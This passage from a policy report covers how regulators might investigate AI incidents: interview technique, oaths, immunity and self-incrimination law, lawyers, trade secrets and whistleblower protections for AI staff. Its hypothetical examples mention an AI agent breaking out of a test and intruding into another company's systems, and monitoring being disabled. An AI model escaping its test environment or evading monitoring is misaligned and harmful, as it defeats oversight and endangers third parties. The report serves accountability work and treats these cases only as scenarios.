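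Köhnken and colleagues (1999), in *The cognitive interview*, pooled 42 studies with nearly 2,500 interviewees. Compared with an ordinary interview, the cognitive interview increased the number of correct details by 0.87 standard deviations, a large effect, and the number of incorrect details by 0.28. The share of details that were correct stayed about the same. Memon, Meissner and Fraser (2010), in *The Cognitive Interview*, found similar results after another decade of research, including for modified versions of the technique.

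The evidence is unusually good for an interviewing method, but it comes largely from people who had watched a film or a staged event and had no reason to hold back. Recalling one of forty similar meetings is harder for an engineer, and no memory technique will help with a witness who has decided to hide something. *The practical relevance of investigative interviewing research* (2026) also warns that gaps in the published research make new methods difficult for practitioners to judge.

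A second interview is usually worth holding. *Are Two Interviews Better Than One?* (Odinot, Memon and colleagues, 2013) found that people questioned twice about a filmed event recalled new details the second time, with little loss of accuracy. The gain was smallest when the first interview came a week after the film.

An early written account can also help witnesses remember more. Horry and colleagues (2020) reviewed studies of a form that lets witnesses record their own memories. They report that witnesses who use it tend to give more correct details, typically with more errors too. MacLean, Gabbert and Hope (2019), in *The Self-Administered Witness Interview Tool (SAW-IT)*, adapted the form for workplace incidents. In the ChatCharlie experiment, people who gave an initial account to a chatbot remembered more in a later interview with a person.

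The day after an AI agent breaks out of a test, investigators should ask everyone involved to write down what they remember. If investigators first ask five months later, as with model K, they should let people look at their messages before writing anything they have to sign. FINRA's outside reviewers advised against demanding written recollections too early, but they were thinking of an enforcement case, in which an honest mistake on paper can later look like a lie.

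### Vague and precise questions

An open question can still be specific. "Tell me everything that happened on the day the scores came in" allows a long answer about one day. If the interviewer instead asks "Were there any concerns?", a witness who had a doubt about grading can truthfully say no because they decided it wasn't a concern.

| Vague question | Precise question | Record that tests the answer |
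|---|---|---|
| Did you test K properly? | Which virology tests did you run on K between 1 April and 3 June, and with what settings? | Full list of test runs |
| Were any results worrying? | What was the highest score you saw with any settings, even if you thought it was wrong? | Raw score files, and a new run on the saved copy of K |
| Was the grading reliable? | Which answers did you regrade, and did you check the run that scored 48% in the same way? | Grading history for both runs |
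| Did you tell anyone? | Whom did you tell first about the 71% score, on what day, and how? | Chat messages, access records for the results page |
| Why isn't it in the report? | Who deleted the paragraph about it on 28 May, and who asked for the change? | Version history and comments on the draft |
| Did management know? | What had you read or heard about the April run when you approved the report? | Briefing papers, approval record |
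| Is anything else missing? | Which other results appeared in a draft but not in the published report? | Comparison of the drafts |

The question about regrading is the most likely to reveal unintended bias. People check results they dislike more carefully than results they like, and a team that looked for errors only in the 71% run could have lowered that score without lying.

Investigators should ask precise questions after the witness has given their own account, because such questions reveal what the investigators know and can plant details in an honest person's memory. A neutral tone also helps. In experiments with suspects, accusatory questioning produced more true confessions and more false ones than direct questioning did. Interviewers who tried to gather information got at least as many true confessions with fewer false ones, although few studies have been done.

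### What an oath adds

Experiments mostly support the belief that an oath makes people more honest, but the size of the effect varies a lot. In *Does the oath enhance truth-telling in eyewitness testimony?*, Jacquemet, Launay and colleagues (2026) showed people a video, asked them questions about it, and paid some of them for lying. Taking an oath reduced deception by 39% (95% confidence interval 20% to 60%), and honest participants who took it did no worse than those who didn't.

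The wording matters. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money in an online task, reported their own earnings and paid a 35% tax on what they reported. Ten of the oaths clearly made them more honest. The preprint, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (2024), gives the results for each wording:

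| What participants promised | Share of earnings they reported |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.3% |
| To give honest information "upon my honor" | 84.5% |
| To give honest information in the study | 85.0% |
| To give honest information, having acknowledged that misreporting was forbidden | 89.4% |
| To report their final income from the task honestly | 89.7% |

Solemn language added nothing, but naming the exact act in the promise cut the unreported share from 17.7% to 10.3%. Making the promise just before reporting, rather than at the start, also helped slightly. An investigator could therefore follow the standard oath with a short promise about the matter at hand, made just before the most important questions. For model K, the witness might say, "I will tell you about every run I know of that scored above 60%, including any I think were faulty."

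There are reasons to expect a smaller effect from a real oath. Zickfeld and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 124 results that found a modest average effect, perhaps half as large once the analysts allowed for unpublished failures. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, business students under oath told fewer lies that hurt the other player, but no fewer lies that benefited both. An engineer who believes that the 71% was a fluke, and that publicity would only frighten people, may see silence as a harmless lie of that kind. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found that a sense of commitment to a partner made no difference to honesty, which is slightly more encouraging, although a partner in an online game is hardly comparable to a colleague of five years.

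The participants did not risk prison for lying or their careers for telling the truth, so the effect on AI staff could be larger or smaller. If an oath reduced withholding by the same 39%, it would raise *d* from 0.3 to about 0.57, and the chance of success with twelve randomly chosen people from 31% to 51%. This probably overestimates the effect, since refusing to tell a direct lie is easier than volunteering a secret.

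An oath also has drawbacks. It usually brings lawyers and a court reporter into the room and makes the conversation more formal. Interviewers can skip it in early talks with engineers about how the tests work, but the people who decided what went into the report should answer under oath.

### Recording and checking

A recording preserves the exact question and answer, which a perjury case depends on, and it lets the interviewer concentrate. *The effects of cognitive load* (2021) warns that interviewers who misremember what a witness said may ask worse questions later. One person should ask the questions while a second follows the documents and notes what the first has missed. Some people say less when they are recorded, however, as the taped scientists in Iraq may have done. For a first conversation with a nervous junior employee, careful notes by two officials may work better.

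Investigators also need to consider where the recording goes. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* used Google Meet to record its interviews and either OpenAI's Whisper or Otter, a commercial service, to transcribe them. That was reasonable for an academic study with the participants' consent. A regulator investigating Google shouldn't store its witnesses' answers on Google's servers, though it could safely run Whisper on its own computers.

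Within a day or two of each interview, someone should list every factual claim in the transcript and look for a record that would confirm or contradict it. Suppose K's team leader testifies that the April grading looked unreliable and that the team planned to repeat the run after launch, but the company's job queue shows that nobody scheduled a repeat until the day after the preservation order arrived. A busy team can forget to schedule a run, so this doesn't prove that the team leader lied, but it's an obvious subject for a second interview.

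Small changes in a witness's story deserve less suspicion than they usually get. *Consistency across Repeated Eyewitness Interviews* explains that police officers and lawyers tend to take inconsistency as a sign that a witness is generally unreliable, but research has found at most a weak link between the two. At least one version must be wrong when a witness contradicts an earlier statement, but a witness who adds a detail in a second interview may have remembered it since the first.

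### Letting the company respond

The company should see the findings before the regulator publishes or acts on them, partly out of fairness and partly because investigators make technical mistakes. The SEC's version of this step is the Wells notice, in which staff tell a company or person that they plan to recommend charges and invite a reply. Debevoise's *New SEC Enforcement Cookbook Serves Up A More Transparent Wells Process* (2026) explains that recipients can now see more of the investigative file, including important evidence they couldn't otherwise obtain. According to Winston & Strawn's *SEC Division of Enforcement releases revised enforcement manual* (2026), the manual calls for meetings with a senior official within four weeks and encourages companies to submit an expert report when the charges are technical.

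In the case of model K, the company's expert might show that 12 of the 142 answers the software marked correct in the April run were actually wrong. The corrected score would be 65%, still above the threshold, so the regulator would have to change its figure but not its main finding.

The regulator has to decide how much to show the company. Full transcripts make the company's reply more useful, but in a team of five they also reveal who said what. Documents and draft findings will often be enough for a first reply, although a company facing a penalty can fairly demand more. The regulator should normally interview every important witness before it shares any of this material, because people who have read the draft findings can shape their answers to fit them. If K were still on sale with weak safeguards, the regulator shouldn't wait four weeks to warn of the danger.

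### When the answers stop being useful

Rehearsed witnesses tend to repeat each other's phrases or those in the company's public statement. They tend to speak fluently about the decision but vaguely about who else was in the room. Interviewers can ask for details that witnesses are unlikely to have prepared, such as where people sat, or ask them to recount events in reverse order, and then compare the answers of people they questioned separately. They can also ask which documents a witness looked at beforehand, though preparation isn't suspicious in itself, since careful witnesses reread their messages. These methods take time and can make an honest person with a poor memory for small details look evasive.

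Forgetfulness is harder to deal with, because much of it is real. It becomes suspicious when a witness remembers everything favourable about a meeting and nothing else. In his 1998 deposition in the US government's competition case against Microsoft, Bill Gates repeatedly said he didn't recall emails he had written. The government's lawyers played the video in court alongside the emails, which damaged his credibility. An interviewer should ask whether the witness denies that something happened or only can't remember it, and who else would know. It then makes sense to show the document, although this reveals what the investigators have and may lead an honest witness to confuse reading about an event with remembering it.

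Interviewers without technical knowledge may not notice that they've received a useless answer. If they ask whether K stayed below the threshold, the team leader could truthfully reply, "Yes, in the configuration we released." A lawyer might move on, while an engineer who runs such tests would ask about the other configurations. Interviewers who lack this knowledge may also spend most of an hour having the witness explain terms. The remedy is to include a technical expert with authority to ask questions. Such experts are scarce and expensive, and many have worked for the developers or hope to, so the agency has to check for conflicts of interest. Experts can also lead witnesses by suggesting an explanation too early.

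The most serious failure may come after an investigation, if staff stop writing their concerns down. Companies can also limit the written record themselves. For years, Google deleted employees' internal chats after 24 hours unless someone turned the history on, and it left employees to decide which chats to keep even during litigation. In *Epic v. Google* (2023), a judge told the jury it could assume the lost messages would have hurt Google's case. In 2024, the judge in the government's case over Google's search business found that the company had also trained staff to avoid certain words and to copy lawyers into sensitive emails.

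Engineers who have watched a colleague spend a day explaining one careless joke to investigators will start calling each other instead of typing, without anyone telling them to. Signs of this include a sudden fall in messages on a team's channel, more requests to discuss something "offline", lawyers copied into routine test results, and risk forms on which nobody ever objects. It is unclear how large the effect would be at an AI developer, but it would harm the developer as well as investigators. The night shift or a new team leader can read a written warning but may never hear about a spoken one. With fewer written records, staff would more often miss connections like the one between OpenAI's warning signs in May and its alarm in July.

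A regulator can require developers to record things such as who approved each high-risk test, every objection and the answer to it, and every result cut from a safety report. It can also forbid automatic deletion in the channels where staff discuss these matters. But these rules add paperwork and create a store of sensitive material that hackers would want, and staff who know that an official may read a form will fill it in defensively. How investigators treat candid notes probably matters more than any form. Staff have less reason to stop writing things down if investigators count an early written warning in its author's favour and don't quote clumsy jokes out of context. To do this, investigators sometimes have to leave an embarrassing line out of a public report, even when it would have made their case more vivid.

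## The witness's rights and the company's secrets

An investigator can promise to treat a witness's candid notes fairly, but can't control how a prosecutor later uses the notes or the witness's answers about them. Witnesses therefore need to know which questions they can lawfully refuse to answer. Some answers would also be valuable to competitors, hackers and foreign governments, so the company will want a say in who hears them.

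### Silence under the Fifth Amendment

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution gives witnesses a privilege against self-incrimination. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), a witness can invoke it in any kind of proceeding, including an agency's investigation. The privilege covers any answer that the witness reasonably believes could help a prosecutor, directly or by leading to other evidence.

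Suppose an FTC lawyer asks an engineer whether she knew that a test environment had internet access. If she did, and an agent then broke into another company, she might reasonably fear charges under the federal hacking law, though prosecutors would have to prove intent. If she deleted logs after the investigation began, she has a much stronger reason to stay silent. She can't refuse to answer just because the answer would embarrass her, get her fired or expose her to a lawsuit. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Balsys* (1998) that fear of foreign prosecution isn't enough either, so an engineer who feared only a British hacking charge would have to answer.

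A witness who wants to rely on the privilege against self-incrimination must still attend and claim it as the questions come up. If she answers without claiming it, courts generally treat the answer as voluntary, even if she was under subpoena, and prosecutors can use it. If she does claim it, the judge or jury in a civil case may assume that the answer would have hurt her, and her employer can usually fire her for failing to cooperate.

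Companies have no privilege against self-incrimination. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an employee who holds company records must hand them over even if they incriminate the employee. Most of what an AI engineer writes at work belongs to the company, so investigators can usually get the documents even if the engineer refuses to explain them. When an agency demands testimony from the company itself, the company must find a representative who can answer without incriminating themselves.

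Pressure from a private employer doesn't normally count as compulsion. If a developer's lawyers tell an engineer to answer their questions or lose his job, the company can pass his answers to prosecutors, who can use them against him. But the answers do count as compelled if the government is effectively running the interview. In *United States v. Connolly* (2019), a federal judge found that the authorities had outsourced an investigation to Deutsche Bank's lawyers, so a trader's answers to those lawyers were compelled. If a regulator tells a developer whom to question and what to ask, a court could find those answers compelled too.

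### Buying testimony with immunity

The government can overcome the privilege against self-incrimination by granting the witness use immunity. Section 6002 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, in the part titled *Immunity of Witnesses*, allows this in proceedings before courts, federal agencies and Congress. It protects witnesses from the use of both their answers and evidence derived from them.

The witnesses in *Kastigar* refused to answer a California grand jury even with use immunity, and a judge held them in contempt. They argued that the Constitution entitled them to transactional immunity, which bars any prosecution for the events a witness describes. Earlier federal statutes had granted this broader protection. The Supreme Court disagreed with the witnesses, because use immunity left them in substantially the same position as if they had stayed silent.

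They had a better argument about enforcement. A prosecutor who has read someone's testimony may pick up a name or a lead from it, and the witness may never be able to trace how. The Court answered by requiring prosecutors to prove that all their evidence comes from "a legitimate source wholly independent of the compelled testimony". If an immunised engineer reveals where a missing batch of logs is, prosecutors can use those logs against her employer, but they can't use them against her unless they prove they found them some other way.

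Under section 6004 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, an agency needs the attorney general's approval to grant a witness immunity. The agency must also judge that the testimony may be necessary to the public interest and that the witness has refused, or is likely to refuse, to give it. The list of agencies that can use this procedure includes the FTC, the SEC, the NRC, the NTSB and every executive department. An AI regulator inside the Commerce Department would qualify once Congress let it issue subpoenas and take sworn testimony. A new independent commission would qualify only if Congress added it to the list.

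A congressional committee that wants to immunise a witness must apply to a court. Two-thirds of the full committee must approve the request. The attorney general must get ten days' notice and can delay the order by up to twenty days, but can't veto it. Democrats will hold about 60% of House seats from January. If committee seats follow roughly the same split, a House committee would need some Republican votes to immunise an engineer.

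Giving a witness immunity for a public hearing can make a later conviction very hard to sustain. In 1987 Congress gave immunity to Oliver North, a White House aide involved in secret arms sales to Iran, and millions watched him testify on television. A jury later convicted him of three crimes, but an appeals court set the convictions aside because trial witnesses might have drawn on his testimony.

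### How British interviews undid an American conviction

Anthony Allen and Anthony Conti, the defendants in the Second Circuit case *United States v. Allen* (2017), had worked in London for Rabobank, a Dutch bank that helped set LIBOR. In 2013 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) compelled both men to answer questions under British law, which restricted the use of their answers but not the use of leads from those answers.

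The US Justice Department, which was investigating the same conduct, saw the danger and agreed with the FCA to keep the two inquiries apart. Its staff interviewed each witness before the FCA did, so that the department's evidence couldn't come from compelled answers.

The problem arose through a colleague, Paul Robson. In January 2013 he told the FCA that no one at Rabobank had acted improperly. That November the FCA opened a case against him and, following its normal procedure, sent him the evidence, including Allen's and Conti's testimony. He spent two or three days reading it, marked up the transcripts and wrote about five pages of notes. The FCA then dropped its case, American prosecutors charged him, and he agreed to cooperate. An FBI agent relayed his account to the grand jury that indicted Allen and Conti, and he testified at their trial in 2015. The jury convicted both on all counts,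 and the judge sentenced Allen to two years in prison and Conti to a year and a day.

After the trial, the judge held a hearing on Robson's reading of the transcripts and accepted that his evidence came from his own experience at the bank, but the Second Circuit did not accept this. Of the 58 topics that Robson covered at trial, 27 had also come up in Allen's compelled testimony and 18 in Conti's. He had described a quarrel on the trading desk that he never mentioned to the FCA, and the hearing didn't establish whether he had seen it or only read about it. The defence couldn't check his notes because he claimed attorney-client privilege over them. Since his account had changed so much after he read the transcripts, his bare denial that they had influenced him couldn't meet the prosecutors' burden of proof. The Second Circuit reversed the convictions and dismissed the indictment.

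The Justice Department had warned that a hostile government could sabotage American cases by questioning a suspect and publishing the answers. The judges replied that answers from a sham inquiry might not count as compelled. But if a genuine inquiry is badly coordinated, American prosecutors bear the risk that it will damage their case.

NYU's *The Second Circuit Clarifies How U.S. Constitutional Principles Apply in Multijurisdictional Investigations* argues that the decision may affect only a narrow set of cases, partly because British financial law produced facts so well suited to the ruling. AI incidents could easily be among those cases, because an agent can break into systems in several countries in one night, and the Health and Safety Executive and other British bodies can also compel answers.

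The separation between the agencies worked, but nothing stopped one witness from seeing another's testimony. Before the first interview, regulators investigating the same incident should agree on who questions whom first, and agree not to show a witness someone else's compelled answers without asking the other regulators. They should also record each person's account before that person reads anything. According to the Second Circuit, prosecutors can typically meet their burden with such a record, but Robson's earlier account contradicted what he said later.

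Fairness makes this harder. The FCA sent Robson the transcripts so that he could defend himself, and companies have a similar claim to see the Commission's file under Regulation 2026/1755. A regulator could let a suspect's lawyer read the transcripts without giving the suspect a copy, but the lawyer would then find it hard to take instructions.

Investigators of AI companies can rely heavily on logs that existed before anyone testified. They could lose that advantage if they loaded compelled transcripts into the same AI tool that prosecutors use to search the logs, because it would then be hard to prove that the transcripts hadn't guided the search. *Allen* protects only individuals, so prosecutors can still use an engineer's compelled answers against the company.

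### The right to silence in Europe

Ernest Saunders ran the brewer Guinness in 1986, when it secretly propped up its own share price during its takeover of the drinks company Distillers. Government inspectors questioned him under a law that made refusing to answer punishable by up to two years in prison. At his trial, prosecutors spent three days reading his answers to the jury and used them to contradict his testimony. The jury convicted him in 1990.

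In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that Saunders's trial was unfair because prosecutors used answers he had been compelled to give. The court ruled that even a denial can incriminate a defendant if prosecutors use it to attack his honesty, rejecting the British government's argument that Saunders had never incriminated himself. In a written answer to the House of Lords (1997), the government interpreted the ruling as concerning the use of answers in court, not the power to demand them. Parliament later restricted that use under many statutes, but British regulators can still compel people to answer questions.

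EU law lets some suspects stay silent from the start. In *DB v Commissione Nazionale per le Società e la Borsa (Consob)* (2021), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Italian markets regulator had fined a man €300,000 for insider dealing and another €50,000 for repeatedly postponing a hearing and then declining to answer questions. According to the court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-481/19* (2021), a person may stay silent if the answers might establish criminal liability or liability for an administrative penalty "of a criminal nature", but must still attend the hearing and may not use delaying tactics.

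This right is broader than the American one, since a US witness who fears only a civil penalty has to answer. In the EU, as in the US, companies get less protection than individuals. In competition cases they must answer purely factual questions, though they don't have to admit an infringement. The AI Act's fines for model providers fall on companies, so an engineer who wanted to stay silent would probably have to point to some other risk, such as liability under a national hacking law.

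### Whose lawyer is in the room

A company's lawyer represents the company, not the employee being interviewed. Before an internal interview, a careful company lawyer explains this and warns that the company may decide to disclose what the employee says. A personal lawyer owes loyalty only to the witness, even if the company pays, and can advise a junior engineer to seek immunity and describe what her manager did. Companies also often hire one outside lawyer for a group of witnesses. This saves money and gives each witness a lawyer who already knows the facts, but it works only while the witnesses' interests match.

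The US Administrative Procedure Act gives anyone an agency compels to appear the right to a lawyer, which courts have interpreted to mean a lawyer of the witness's choice. The D.C. Circuit's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Frank Csapo* (1976) shows how strong that right is. Csapo was a vice president of Stirling Homex, a modular housing maker that went bankrupt two years after going public. The SEC wanted to question him without his two lawyers, who had already represented eight other witnesses. Three of those clients were principal targets of the investigation, and former officers had testified that one of those three clients offered to arrange lawyers for them.

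The court still ruled for Csapo. To exclude a lawyer, an agency must have "concrete evidence" that the lawyer's presence would obstruct the investigation, and representing several witnesses doesn't prove that. The witness decides whether to accept a conflict of interest, once the lawyer has explained the risks. Csapo kept his lawyers even after they told him in writing that they would resolve any conflict in favour of the three targets.

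In 1990 the NRC tried to set a lower standard for nuclear safety investigations, adopting a rule that let its officials exclude a shared lawyer if they had a "reasonable basis" to expect harm to the inquiry. It had found that employees hesitated to say anything against their employer in front of a lawyer the employer had chosen, and that some company lawyers openly said they would report everything back. The agency argued that obstructing a nuclear investigation could endanger the public, whereas obstructing an SEC investigation mainly threatened people's money.

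The D.C. Circuit struck down the rule in *Professional Reactor Operator Society v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1991). It held that the right to a lawyer is the same at every agency unless Congress expressly provides otherwise. The court let the NRC keep other witnesses and their lawyers out of an interview, but the NRC conceded that this alone wouldn't stop one lawyer from sitting through each interview in turn. The US futures regulator's rules still had a "reasonable basis" standard in January 2025, according to FindLaw. That standard might not survive a challenge in the same court.

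Shared lawyers may do less harm than the NRC feared. A FINRA hearing officer in another case saw little risk that a lawyer's presence would discourage witnesses from speaking freely, and thought witnesses were unlikely to risk their careers by lying. But the NRC worried mostly about what witnesses would leave out, and an engineer can leave out a lot without lying.

An AI regulator that relied on the *Csapo* standard could rarely exclude a developer's lawyer from an employee's interview. Congress could bar the developer's lawyers from these interviews and require the developer to pay for separate lawyers for its employees. Even without a new law, an interviewer can ask on the record who is paying the lawyer, whom else the lawyer represents, and whether the witness knows they may choose a different one.

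### Legal advice and the facts behind it

Attorney-client privilege covers what a client and a lawyer tell each other, not the facts they discuss, so it doesn't give a witness the right to stay silent about those facts. The leading case is *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). A drug company's lawyers had sent managers a questionnaire about payments to foreign officials, and the Supreme Court held that the tax authorities couldn't demand the replies. The authorities could still ask the managers what they had paid and to whom, and had already interviewed some 25 of them.

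An investigator can't ask an engineer at OpenAI "What did you tell the company's lawyer about the alarm on 5 July?" but can ask "What did you see on your screen when the alarm went off?" An ordinary engineering log doesn't become privileged when someone forwards it to a lawyer. In *Upjohn* the privilege belonged to the company, so an employee usually can't waive it. An interviewer who is offered a lawyer's memo should therefore check before reading it.

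Reports on technical incidents are harder to classify. After the 2019 theft of data on about 100 million Capital One customers and applicants, the bank tried to withhold a security firm's report, arguing that its lawyers had commissioned it for litigation. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing, because it would have needed much the same report even without litigation. A developer that routinely investigates escaped agents may likewise be unable to withhold a report by running that investigation through its lawyers.

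Companies have a good reason not to share privileged reports voluntarily. In *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), the federal appeals court that covers California held that someone who voluntarily gives privileged documents to the government can no longer withhold them from private opponents. Congress has made an exception for banks, which can show such documents to their regulators without losing the privilege against anyone else. The same exception for AI developers would do the public little harm and would remove this reason to withhold the reports.

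### Confidentiality agreements

Most AI company staff have signed agreements to keep their employer's information secret. These agreements don't excuse them from obeying a valid subpoena, because a private contract can't cancel a duty owed to the state. Many agreements allow disclosures that the law requires, though some also oblige the employee to tell the company first. That notice may give the company time to seek protection for its secrets, but also to coach the witness.

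The agreement matters much more in a voluntary interview. An engineer who informally describes an unreleased training method to an official could be sued for breach of contract or misuse of a trade secret, unless a whistleblower law covers the conversation. An investigator can ask the company for a written release, like the permission Anthropic gave staff to share confidential information with METR. If the company refuses, the investigator can compel the interview, as the FCA generally does even with willing witnesses.

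### Keeping the company's secrets

Trade secrets don't entitle a witness to refuse an agency's questions. The witness can ask to answer in private, but the agency usually decides. In *FCC v. Schreiber*, an executive of the television company MCA feared that testifying publicly before the US communications regulator would expose trade secrets to competitors. A trial judge ordered the agency to exclude the public, but the Supreme Court reversed that part of the order in 1965. It held that the agency could insist on a public session unless the witness showed a good reason for a closed one.

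FTC investigators already question witnesses in closed sessions. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The FTC Act adds an exemption for material the agency obtains by compulsion in an investigation. A federal employee who unlawfully discloses trade secrets can go to prison for up to a year and must be fired.

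Some AI secrets need more than a closed door:

| Information | Main concern | Suitable arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | A competitor could use a single sentence | Few people in the room, a separate sealed transcript, limits on later work for competitors |
| Model security, such as ways around the monitoring | A hacker could use it immediately | Documents stay at the developer's premises, no copies or personal devices |
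| Classified government work | Unauthorised disclosure can be a crime | A secure room, and an interviewer, lawyer and reporter with clearance |
| Export-controlled technical data | Telling a foreign national can count as an export, even inside the United States | Check everyone's nationality and get any licence first |

Under the rules on classified information, an ordinary regulator could have no staff who are allowed to ask the questions. An agency that expects to investigate military uses of AI should get several technical staff cleared in advance, since clearance can take months. Export rules might also affect a video call between a Californian engineer and the European Commission, though they don't cover information the company has already published.

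Developers have reason to fear leaks. In 2025 the OCC disclosed that hackers had broken into its email and read sensitive information about banks' finances. JPMorgan Chase and BNY then reportedly sent it less information electronically. The Constitution also protects members of Congress who reveal a secret in a hearing. A developer can't make an idea secret again once competitors know it. The risk is greater if the regulator compels testimony from every developer and keeps all of it in one place.

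However, most questions about an incident don't touch these secrets. An engineer can say when she noticed that the monitoring was off, whom she told and what he replied without explaining how to defeat the monitoring. An interviewer asking about the pace of AI research can first ask how much faster a new method made the work, and ask how the method works only if there is no other way to test the answer. One or two of the oversight body's technical staff could then hear the details at the developer's office and write down only their conclusion.

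The developer should have to mark each passage it wants kept secret and give a reason. Otherwise its lawyers will tend to mark the whole transcript confidential, and the regulator will struggle to publish anything useful. If the engineer testified that her manager ignored a warning, publication might embarrass the developer, but a competitor would learn nothing about how to build a better model.

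## Protecting staff who speak, and channels for those who come forward

An engineer who testifies that her manager ignored a warning may have to work for that manager the next morning. Use immunity keeps prosecutors from using her answers against her but doesn't protect her job. Whistleblower laws are meant to do that by forbidding employers to punish people for protected disclosures. They also cover staff who report a problem before any investigator asks. As of December 2026, the protection for AI staff depends on where they work, what their job is, and often whether the danger they describe breaks a law.

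### How tips and subpoenas help each other

Investigators can use a tip to decide whom to question. In the earlier example of twelve interviews, picking the right group nearly tripled the chance of learning a hidden fact, and investigators could identify that group from a single message.

In September 2015, Erika Cheung, a former laboratory worker at the blood-testing company Theranos, wrote to the federal agency that oversees such laboratories about tests that kept failing quality checks. Inspectors visited within weeks, and the agency later found that the laboratory had put patients in immediate danger. In 2021 Cheung testified at the fraud trial of the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes.

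A subpoena helps a witness who is willing to talk but afraid to volunteer. Some witnesses ask for one, and lawyers call this a friendly subpoena. It overrides a confidentiality agreement and lets the witness truthfully tell colleagues that she had no choice. It can also hide the source of a tip. If all ten members of a team receive the same subpoena, their manager can't easily tell which of them wrote to the regulator.

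Careless investigators can reveal who tipped them off. A subpoena sent only to the tipster identifies her, and a question about something only she knew may do the same. It is safer to find a document that supports the tip and base the questions on it. Investigators should also give every witness a private way to get back in touch, since some will have more to say when the company's lawyer is not present.

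### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of future profits. That May the news site Vox reported that departing staff had to sign a release with a non-disparagement clause, which barred them for life from criticising OpenAI, and that they couldn't reveal the clause existed. Some had only seven days to decide whether to sign. If they refused, the company could cancel units they had already earned or exclude them from the occasional sales in which staff turned units into cash.

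Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly as its models grew more powerful. He refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the vested equity he risked at nearly $2 million. He has said it made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Because he hadn't signed, he was free to say publicly what he had given up.

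Vox published the terms on 17 May. The next day Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the clause should not have been in any document and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company papers from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel the units. He could have signed them without reading every page, so an interviewer could usefully ask about the conflict.

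On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, and Kokotajlo kept his equity. The company also released former employees from the non-disparagement clause, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual.

OpenAI reversed itself within a week, without an order from any court or regulator. The press was already watching it closely because two leaders of its safety work, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just resigned. A researcher at a less famous company could hardly count on the same result. The law would have done little to help Kokotajlo, because most of what worried him was legal.

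On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously. They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks weren't yet illegal.

The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement clauses against risk-related criticism and to tolerate such criticism at work. They also wanted staff to have an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Their most contentious request was that companies not punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. They accepted that companies may protect trade secrets, but an employee could decide that the channels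 had failed while the company believed it was still investigating.

That summer, anonymous OpenAI staff complained to the SEC about the agreements. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, wrote to Altman about what Grassley's office called the alleged use of "illegally restrictive" non-disclosure agreements.

### What a contract can't forbid

The complaint to the SEC relied on Rule 21F-17, which the agency adopted in 2011. The rule forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

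The SEC can enforce the rule without showing that anyone stayed silent. In its first case, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a warning that it could discipline or fire them for discussing their interviews without its legal department's permission. The SEC knew of no one the warning had silenced. An AI developer that interviews staff after an incident could easily make the same mistake.

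The rule also covers private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company, paid $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing staff give up any SEC whistleblower award.

If an employee contacts the SEC first, the rule also lets SEC staff discuss the possible violation with that person without the consent they might otherwise need from the company's lawyer.

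The rule's main limit is that an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous can rely on it only if the danger bears on what the company told investors. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to write a similar rule for AI. The federal bill they analyse would stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who has already made a protected disclosure. Many employees never make one, because they believe the agreement binds them or don't want to find out in court whether it does.

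Under section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which Congress added in 2016, a person isn't liable under federal or state trade-secret law for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer. The person must do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A person can also include a trade secret in a court filing made under seal.

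An engineer could therefore show her own lawyer a description of an unreleased training method before deciding whether to go to the authorities. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with staff and contractors. An employer that leaves it out of someone's agreement can't claim extra damages or legal fees from that person under federal trade-secret law.

But section 1833(b) doesn't cover a report about a danger that breaks no law, or a disclosure to a journalist or a private evaluator such as METR. It also protects staff only from liability under trade-secret law, so a company might still sue them for breach of contract.

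### The main laws and bills compared

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would be the first federal whistleblower law specifically for AI staff. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with senators from both parties. The last action recorded in Legisletter's bill tracker entry, *S. 1792* (2026), is the bill's referral to a Senate committee that month. According to Sayidali and colleagues, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026.

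New York's law on frontier developers, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower section of its own, unlike California's. AI staff in New York therefore rely on section 740 of the state's labour law, which covers private employers generally.

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Who is covered | What they may report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California's frontier AI act | In force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Breaches of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |
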